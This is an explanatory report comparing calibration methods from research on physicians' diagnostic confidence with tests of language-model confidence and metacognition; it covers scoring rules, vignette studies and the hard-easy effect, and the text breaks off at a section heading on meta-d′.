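# Testing AI metacognition with methods from research on physicians' diagnostic calibration

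## What do calibration and metacognition mean, and how are they scored?

Diagnostic calibration is the agreement between a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis and the chance that the diagnosis is right. Researchers usually measure it with vignettes, which are written patient cases with known diagnoses. A doctor reads each case, names a disease and rates their confidence in the answer. Researchers then compare the ratings with the results over many cases. In the 2020s, computer scientists began testing large language models in much the same way. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text one small piece at a time, and their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones.

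Both lines of research study metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and answers and acting on the result. Calibration is one part of metacognition. Another, which people often confuse with calibration, is being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

Most of the tools for scoring calibration came from outside medicine and AI. Glenn Brier published the squared-error score now called the Brier score in a weather journal in 1950, and by 1980 psychologists were training people to give better-calibrated judgments. Research on clinicians' diagnostic confidence came later. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) found 77 quantitative studies, 35 of them published since 2019. In machine learning, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer image-recognition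 network with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Discussion of metacognition in language models is more recent still, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise from 2023.

### Why a confident error does more harm

A doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis has a reason to order another test or ask a colleague, and either step may expose the mistake. In their editorial *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, Meyer and Singh (2016) list steps that overconfident doctors tend to skip: asking more about the patient's history, looking longer through the records, ordering tests that could disprove the first diagnosis, and making referrals. Too little confidence also causes problems, mostly needless tests and referrals. Meyer and Singh propose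 the link from overconfidence to patient harm as a likely explanation of many diagnostic errors, but they did not measure it.

*What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* covered 16,187 diagnoses, of which 765 differed from the reference diagnosis in a clinically important way. Pathologists were wrong more often when they reported low confidence: in a third of cases read on digital slides and just over half of those read under a microscope, compared with a little under 5% overall. But 514 of the 765 errors, about two thirds, carried a confidence score of 7, which the study counts as high, so rechecking only the doubtful cases would have missed them.

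The same reasoning applies to a language model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model is less confident when it is wrong, a user can check its low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. If the other is equally confident in every answer, its confidence doesn't help the user find the errors. People act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. When one program passes its output to another without human review, an overconfident mistake carries over into the later steps.

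Developers seldom report whether their models' confidence falls when the models are likely to be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had included some in its report on the older GPT-4. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

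### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Studies of doctors mostly rely on the doctor's own rating of their confidence, usually on a scale from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. A model's confidence can be measured in more ways.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to add a number to its answer, such as "80% sure". This works with any model on almost any question, and ordinary users can see this form of confidence. However, the number depends partly on how the request is worded and which scale is offered.

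A second way to measure confidence is to use the probabilities the model computes as it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B", compared with the other letters, can serve as confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens already written. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is doubtful. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60. Researchers often correct for this by taking the root that matches the number of tokens, here the tenth, which brings the figure back to 0.95. They can also ask the model in a separate step whether its answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to the word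 "true".

The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the answers can differ. If nine out of ten runs give the same answer, the evaluator takes the model's confidence in that answer to be 90%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a similar theory from psychology, in which a person's feeling of certainty comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind.

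These readings can differ for the same model on the same question, so a result about "the model's confidence" means little unless we know which reading produced it. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that in models trained to follow instructions, stated numbers are sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. Both findings can be true because separating right answers from wrong ones is a different property from calibration.

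### Bias, calibration and sensitivity

Given $N$ answers, let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every score below uses only these two numbers per answer.

Confidence bias is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)$$

A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative bias means underconfidence. Because bias is an average, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence on half its answers and 100% on the other half, and is right 80% of the time on both halves. Its bias is zero, even though it is underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second.

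Calibration is stricter, since it requires confidence to match accuracy at every level. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, the probability of being right given confidence $p$ must equal $p$, for every $p$. No test has enough answers at exactly 0.83 to check that directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted mean of the gaps:

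$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A perfect ECE is zero. In the example of the two halves, each half is off by 20 points, so the ECE is 0.2 although the bias is zero.

Metacognitive sensitivity concerns separation. It is high when right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are. The usual score is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that one would win. Counting a tie as half a win,

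$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\Bigr],$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

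The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer given at 60% confidence adds 0.36 to the sum, while one given at 95% adds 0.90. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability of being right gives the best expected score.

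### Two models, one hundred questions

Two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% confidence for its right answers and 75% for its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 right answers | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | 80% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 91% |
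| Bias | 0 | +0.11 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1145 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so bias and ECE are zero. All 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of correct and incorrect answers are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

Model B's right answers are in a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.95, a gap of 0.05. Its wrong answers are in a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.75, a gap of 0.75. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.19. The bias is smaller than the ECE because the slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in all 1,600 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1145.

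Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is poorly calibrated, but Model B's confidence is more useful to a human reviewer who has time to check only 20 of the 100 answers. Model B's 20 least confident answers are exactly its 20 errors, so the reviewer can catch them all by checking those. Model A's confidence reflects only its average accuracy, which doesn't help the reviewer find particular errors. A random 20 of its answers will contain about four errors, and the reviewer will miss the other 16 or so.

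In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found real models that behave much like Model A. They sampled answers to mathematics questions from three small open models and found that stated confidence clustered on a few high values for right and wrong answers alike, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracted the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. They explain that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values a model produces, and the model rarely produced a low one. It improved its average confidence by switching between a few values it used often. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to distrust any claim of improved calibration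 that rests on ECE alone. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the combination of zero ECE and chance-level ranking a degenerate case, and pairs the two measures for that reason.

Model B has a fault too. A user who sees 75% will expect three answers in four to be right, but none are. This fault is much easier to repair than Model A's. Guo and colleagues describe histogram binning, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy that answers at that level achieved on a separate set of questions. If B's pattern held on those questions, 95% would become 100% and 75% would become 0%, and B would be perfect on every score in the table. Relabelling can't help Model A, because A gives every answer the same confidence and would still do so with a new value.

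Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC below calibration because they consider it harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. That seems right for a person reading a single answer with a confidence score, but wrong for a hospital or company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human, since choosing those answers depends on how the scores rank them. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, hold that calibration and sensitivity are both vital, because users misread the score when calibration is poor and the score carries no information when sensitivity is zero.

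The Brier score responds to both properties, so reporting it alone doesn't show how a model did on each. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution (sorting answers into groups with different accuracy), plus a term that depends only on how often the model is right. Both models are 80% accurate, so that last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each. Model A has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.16. Model B has a penalty of 0.1145 and a credit of 0.16, so its score is 0.1145.

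A perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee a better Brier score, though. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who gives 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Over the same 100 questions, that person would have an AUROC of 1 but a Brier score of about 0.196, worse than Model A's. A single Brier score therefore cannot show whether a model is well calibrated, good at spotting its errors, or a bit of both.

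The other scores can also mislead. ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are set. If one bin covers 50% to 100%, Model B's two groups merge, their opposite gaps partly cancel, and its ECE drops from 0.19 to 0.11 without any change in its answers. AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task, so psychologists comparing subjects of different skill prefer meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by task performance.

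Medical papers also use "calibration" for several different measures, so two studies that both report good calibration could be describing nearly opposite abilities. Aiyer and colleagues found 33 studies that analysed calibration, some in more than one way. Thirteen took the difference between confidence and accuracy, which is bias. Eleven took the difference between confidence on right diagnoses and confidence on wrong ones, a measure of sensitivity. Thirteen used a correlation or regression, either over one clinician's cases or across clinicians. The analyses across clinicians show only that better diagnosticians are more confident, not that any of them can spot their own mistakes. Model A beats Model B on bias, but on the sensitivity measure B scores 20 points and A scores none.

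### What "metacognition" means for a model

Meyer and Singh use the textbook definition of metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking. That is clear enough for doctors but hard to apply to a program, and Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers use the word whenever a model rereads and revises its output. The narrower definitions in their review include a model judging its competence from internal representations, believing that it knows a claim (whether or not the claim is true), and changing strategy when the task changes. Psychologists usually divide metacognition into monitoring, which is assessing oneself, and control, which is acting on that assessment.

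Researchers disagree about whether a model's self-assessment reflects knowledge about itself. People are thought to have privileged access to their own thoughts, and Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which language models predicted their own behaviour better than another model could. However, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own. Apparent self-knowledge could therefore be knowledge about the question, which an outside observer might also have. The two results need not conflict, since predicting one's own behaviour and rating one's confidence are different tasks. Some researchers go further and hold that models merely imitate the self-assessment in their training text.

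This report uses "metacognition" in a behavioural sense. It covers monitoring, seen in how confidence relates to right and wrong answers, and control, seen in what the model does next, such as declining to answer or asking for more information. This definition does not imply consciousness, which Liu and colleagues also regard as unnecessary for metacognition. Behavioural tests can be run on both doctors and models, and they measure behaviour that affects patients and users.

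A model that has only learned which questions are hard for everybody will score well above 0.5 on AUROC. That may be good enough for sorting answers into "check" and "don't check", but the model will miss its own errors on questions that look easy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models to forecast whether they would answer factual questions correctly. They concluded that such training may not teach a model to detect the errors it makes with confidence.

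## What do written cases of graded difficulty reveal about doctors, and what would they add to AI tests?

Researchers can test whether doctors' confidence follows their accuracy by using cases of graded difficulty. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong should be much less confident on a case that most of their colleagues would miss.

### Four cases and 118 doctors

In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013) gave 118 general internists across the United States four previously validated vignettes, two easier and two harder. CRICO, the malpractice insurer of the Harvard medical community, described two of the cases in a podcast about the study. One of the easier cases was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping lower abdominal pain, anaemia, weight loss and blood in his stool. One of the harder cases was a 68-year-old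 man with fever, fatigue, joint pains without swelling, and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms to the side.

The doctors received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and finally the definitive test. After each stage they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the definitive test they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or a chance to look something up.

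The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, out of 10, was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If we read a rating of 7.2 as a 72% chance of being right, which the doctors may not have meant, they were 17 points overconfident on the easier cases and 58 points overconfident on the harder ones. The gap grew because accuracy fell by about 50 points while confidence fell by only 8.

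More confident doctors asked for fewer extra tests. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that doctors didn't seek help when they most needed it. That slightly overstates the results, since doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases. The link between confidence and testing is also only a correlation, from an online exercise in which doctors weren't treating patients, so it doesn't show that making doctors less confident would lead them to order the right tests.

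The wider literature is mostly consistent with this. Aiyer and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024 and followed up citations. Of their 77 studies, 44 used text vignettes and 19 varied the difficulty or complexity of the cases. Only 33 analysed calibration. Of the rest, 20 did not measure accuracy, and 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not analyse how well they matched. Aiyer and colleagues concluded that confidence and accuracy rarely align. Clinicians tended to be overconfident, especially on complex cases, though some studies found underconfidence, particularly among trainees. Experience did not reliably improve calibration, but experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing a complex case and lowering their confidence. As is usual in a scoping review, which maps a field, Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so weak ones count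 as much as strong ones. More than half of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists had found this pattern decades earlier with quiz questions, and they call it the hard–easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and on easy questions it often turns into underconfidence. With two-option general-knowledge questions, people switch from overconfidence to underconfidence when they get about 75% right. According to *The trouble with overconfidence*, people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks and yet believe they did worse than others. They seem to know that the task is hard, but they don't lower their estimate enough.

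In the 1990s, several psychologists argued that the people who wrote the questions had produced much of the overconfidence that seemed to show a built-in bias in human judgment.

### Did the question writers create the overconfidence?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, describe how people answer when they don't know the fact. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger, and remembers only that one of them has a football team in the top national league. In West Germany in 1988–89, when just one city of a pair had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. A person who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure. That confidence is correct if the pairs are a random sample. But quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north,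 and almost everyone wrongly says New York. Someone facing many such questions relies on the same cues and feels just as sure, but is wrong far more often.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students in Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and a second set made up of all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities, drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 people. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time but had an average confidence of 66.7%, making them 13.8 points overconfident. On the city pairs, they were right 71.7% of the time with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the overconfidence was gone. Neither a warning about overconfidence nor the offer of a prize had reduced it.

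But the city questions were also easier, and the hard–easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence on them. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore chose 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge set in difficulty, and the overconfidence returned. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because choosing the hard questions from a random set is itself selection.

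Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, replied that difficulty explained most of the overconfidence. They cited an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky with randomly chosen pairs of American states, in which people were 75% confident about which state had more inhabitants but right 68% of the time. They also cited about 25 results, all from randomly sampled questions. People were overconfident in all five results where accuracy was 65% or lower, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where it was above 78%. Brenner and colleagues also doubted that anyone can say what population a "representative" quiz question should come from, and noted that overconfidence also occurs where nobody selects the questions, such as in physicians' predictions of pneumonia.

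By 2000 there were enough studies to compare question sets of equal difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected 130 results from two-option general-knowledge tests:

| Question sets | Number of sets | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the writer | 95 | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 35 | 72% | 1 point |
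| Chosen by the writer, hard sets matched for accuracy | 29 | 65% | 10 points |
| Drawn at random, hard sets matched for accuracy | 12 | 65% | 5 points |

The matched rows suggest that each side was partly right. Random sampling halves the overconfidence on hard questions but doesn't remove it. The rows compare different studies with different participants, so the ratio is only a rough estimate.

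The objection applies to the harder vignettes too. A case that 94% of internists miss may well be the medical version of New York and Rome, with findings that usually point to some other disease. If so, a confidence of 6.4 could be a fair reading of how often such findings lead to the right answer in ordinary practice. The 58-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident doctors are with their own patients. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that confidence gives almost no warning when a case is misleading, which is when a warning would be most useful.

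### How much of the effect is arithmetic?

Part of the hard–easy effect needs no psychology at all. Let $d$ be the share of right answers on a test and $f$ the average confidence, so that overconfidence is $f-d$. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, writes out how accuracy and overconfidence vary together across tests:

$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\text{cov}(d,f)-\text{var}(d)$$

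The result is negative (the hard–easy effect) whenever accuracy varies more from test to test than confidence does, which is nearly always. Someone who fills in confidence ratings without reading the questions will show the effect, and so will someone whose confidence is exactly right on every question. On a short test, this second person sometimes gets lucky, which raises accuracy and lowers apparent overconfidence at the same time.

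Merkle concludes that we can learn nothing from the effect about how good a judge is. I would apply that conclusion only to the effect's presence, since its size can still be informative.

In Merkle's model, all tests come from the same pool of questions, so they differ only by chance. With many cases that differ in difficulty by design, a well-calibrated judge's overconfidence hardly changes with difficulty, while a careless judge's rises by one point for every point of accuracy lost.

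Juslin and colleagues split the questions in two and measured difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that a lucky run could not affect both measures. They also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale, since a person who wavers around 50% on a scale that starts at 50% can only err upwards. In the random samples from their own laboratory, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

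Luck can't explain the internists' results, because their accuracy fell by 50 percentage points across more than a hundred doctors. Their confidence scale started at zero, so they were free to answer 1 out of 10.

### Medical questions without difficulty grades

AI researchers have far more questions to work with, but they often don't know how hard the questions are. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a bank of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions at medical-student level. Six models answered all 2,000 questions. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model its own answers and had it rate its certainty in each from 0 to 100.

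| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

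Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may have more training data and clearer right answers. But dermatology also had the highest accuracy of any specialty, and social and preventive medicine had the lowest. The hard–easy effect predicts more overconfidence where accuracy is lower, even for a model that handles every specialty the same way. They did not assess question difficulty, and they say that difficulty or question style may explain the gap. Their advice to report calibration by specialty is still sound for users, who face the overconfidence whatever its cause. But a developer who wants to fix it needs to know whether the model has a problem with preventive medicine or with hard questions.

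### Does a model's confidence follow difficulty?

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this directly in a preregistered study of 11 models. Across all question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages.

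Those question sets differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which little besides difficulty varies. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true chance for any guess. This also avoids the problem of luck, because accuracy is a calculated probability rather than a count of right answers. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

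The models differed widely in how much they lowered their confidence as difficulty rose. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence increases with difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of being correct, and a value near 1 means it barely changes. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996. The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 52.8% and 54.2%, so the difference comes from their confidence.

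The same calculation gives about 0.84 for the internists, again reading their ratings as percentages. This is only a rough comparison, because the internists' figure comes from two difficulty levels and a very different task, but it puts them closer to the chat models than to the reasoning models.

LifeEval doesn't show that reasoning models have solved the problem that the doctors had, because anyone can see which of its questions are hard. A margin of one year is plainly narrower than a margin of twenty, whereas a misleading vignette gives no sign that it is misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, comes closer to that situation. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but on the rest their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem hurt performance most when the model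 had rated the problem as easy.

Signals other than a stated number may track difficulty better. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of models, excluding the one under test, that get it wrong. They used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. One signal was how often a model changed its answer when the same problem was presented in different words, layouts or languages. Its rank correlation with difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. For the model's average uncertainty about each next token, the figures were 0.26 and 0.24.

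When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved, unstable answers still correlated with difficulty, at 0.49 on average. So even when a model gets a problem right, its unstable answers can indicate that other models will struggle with it. This is useful for grading questions by difficulty, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because it concerns what is hard for models in general.

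### Many doctors or many cases

A simple calculation shows how far any of these results can carry. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the 95% interval around its accuracy is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points at 50% accuracy and about ±6 at 90%, which is nearer to the accuracy the medical models achieved. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

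ECE also tends to overstate miscalibration in small samples, because it includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fall evenly into four narrow bins around 90% confidence. With only 25 answers per bin, chance alone will put each bin's accuracy about 5 points off on average, so the model's expected ECE is about 0.05, not zero. The 0.041 for skin diseases may therefore reflect little or no real miscalibration. The 0.141 for preventive medicine is harder to explain by chance, but it is the worst of 20 results, and the worst of many noisy results usually overstates the true error. All six models also answered the same 100 questions, so an unlucky draw of ambiguous questions would have worsened all their results.

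The vignette study has plenty of doctors and hardly any cases. When $N$ doctors each see the same $K$ cases, the uncertainty in their average accuracy has three parts:

$$\text{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{doctors}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{KN}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, measuring how much accuracy varies between cases, between doctors, or for all other reasons. Suppose accuracy on hard cases varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two cases, the variation between cases alone gives a standard error of 14 points, and it would still be 14 points with 10,000 doctors. Meyer and colleagues can therefore say much more about how American internists handle those two hard cases than about how they handle hard cases in general.

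Model studies have the opposite weakness. Boie and colleagues used 2,000 questions but tested only six models, four of them from OpenAI. This is not a problem for someone interested in GPT-5 in particular, but it is for their broader conclusion that larger models generally have better metacognition. That conclusion rests mainly on the three sizes of GPT-5, and the two smaller sizes had almost the same ECE. Running each model more times would not make up for the small number of models.

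### What graded cases would add to an AI test

An evaluator who uses the vignette design should fix the difficulty of each case before the test. Grading cases afterwards by the tested model's own mistakes reintroduces the luck that Juslin and colleagues had to remove. Doctors' error rates may not show which cases are hard for models. Bao and colleagues found correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 between difficulty for their eight models and difficulty labels derived from human performance. A panel of other models is probably a better guide, but the evaluator would need to update it, because a case that this year's models get wrong may be easy for next year's.

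Matched pairs of cases would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of specialty. The evaluator writes a textbook version of a case and a second version that differs in one respect. Studies of doctors already make cases harder by adding a second illness or a conflicting finding, as Aiyer and colleagues describe. The two versions share a specialty, length and format, so a change in accuracy or confidence must come from the alteration or from chance. Suppose that, across 200 such pairs, a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while its confidence falls from 92% to 88%. Its confidence has dropped only 4 points for a 30-point drop in accuracy. Overall ECE would combine this failure with the model's results on all other questions, and if the questions were unpaired, a difference in subject matter could also explain the result.

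Pairs of this kind are selected cases, so the argument of Gigerenzer and colleagues applies fully to them. They can show whether a model's confidence changes when a case contains a trap, but not how overconfident the model will be in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a random sample of the cases it will actually be used on. Boie and colleagues sampled at random from a bank of exam questions, so their figures describe only exam questions. A hospital could instead include every patient who comes to its emergency department with chest pain over some months, which would also resolve much of the concern about how to define the population. New cases also can't already be in the training data.

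A random sample can't replace the graded pairs, because it contains too few traps. If 2% of patients have a misleading presentation, 500 random cases will include about ten of them, and the 95% confidence interval at 50% accuracy will be about ±31 points. An evaluator needs both sets and should report them separately, since their average would depend mostly on how many traps the evaluator chose to write. The hospital sample also takes more work than it seems to, because someone has to establish what each patient really had. That can take months of follow-up, and sometimes the diagnosis never becomes clear.

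## Can a test separate general overconfidence from failure to notice one's own errors?

A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may rate her confidence too high on every case, or she may fail to lower it when she makes a mistake. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would correct the first problem but not the second, and confidence bias alone can't show which problem a doctor or a model has.

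Psychologists separate the two problems with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, applied it to 52 physicians in France (19 general practitioners, 18 emergency physicians and 15 neurologists). Each physician read 60 vignettes of patients with an acute headache not caused by injury, and decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours or could wait for days or weeks. Thirty vignettes contained at least one warning sign that makes a headache urgent under official guidelines, such as fever, a stiff neck or a sudden start.

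After each decision, the doctor set a slider between "I make my decision randomly", which the researchers recorded as 50%, and "I am sure of my decision", which they recorded as 100%. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the recorded confidence can be compared directly with accuracy. An internist's confidence rating of 7.2 out of 10 can't be compared this way without assuming that it means a 72% chance of being right.

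### From hits and false alarms to d′

Signal detection theory sorts the decisions into four kinds. If the headache is urgent, answering "urgent" is a hit and answering "non-urgent" is a miss. If it isn't urgent, answering "urgent" is a false alarm and answering "non-urgent" is a correct rejection. Doctors averaged 21.6 hits in the 30 urgent cases and 4.5 false alarms in the 30 non-urgent ones.

The theory supposes that each case leaves the doctor with an impression of how urgent it is. Impressions from non-urgent cases form a bell curve, and impressions from urgent cases form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap, so some harmless headaches seem worse than some dangerous ones. The doctor picks a cutoff and answers "urgent" whenever the impression lies above it. The measure d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

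$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. For the average doctor the hit rate is 21.6/30 = 0.72 and the false alarm rate is 4.5/30 = 0.15, so

$$d' = z(0.72) - z(0.15) = 0.58 + 1.04 = 1.62$$

The same two rates also give the position of the cutoff, called $c$:

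$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\bigr]$$

Zero means no lean toward either answer, and a positive value means reluctance to say "urgent". The neurologists averaged −0.16 and the general practitioners 0.50. The neurologists caught more of the urgent cases (25.7 against 19.4) but also raised more false alarms (6.8 against 2.8). Their d′ was only slightly higher (1.92 against 1.79), and the differences in d′ among the three specialties could be due to chance. The two groups therefore differed mainly in how readily they called a headache urgent.

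The paper gives a mean d′ of 1.77, not 1.62, because Lakhlifi and colleagues calculated d′ for each doctor before averaging. Suppose one doctor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and another has 70% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.81 and differ only in their cutoffs, but averaging their rates first gives 80% and 20%, and a d′ of 1.68. In the real data, calculating d′ from each specialty's mean counts and then averaging raises the result from 1.62 to 1.68, because this no longer combines cautious neurologists with less cautious general practitioners. Calculating d′ for each doctor raises it further, to 1.77.

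### From d′ to meta-d′

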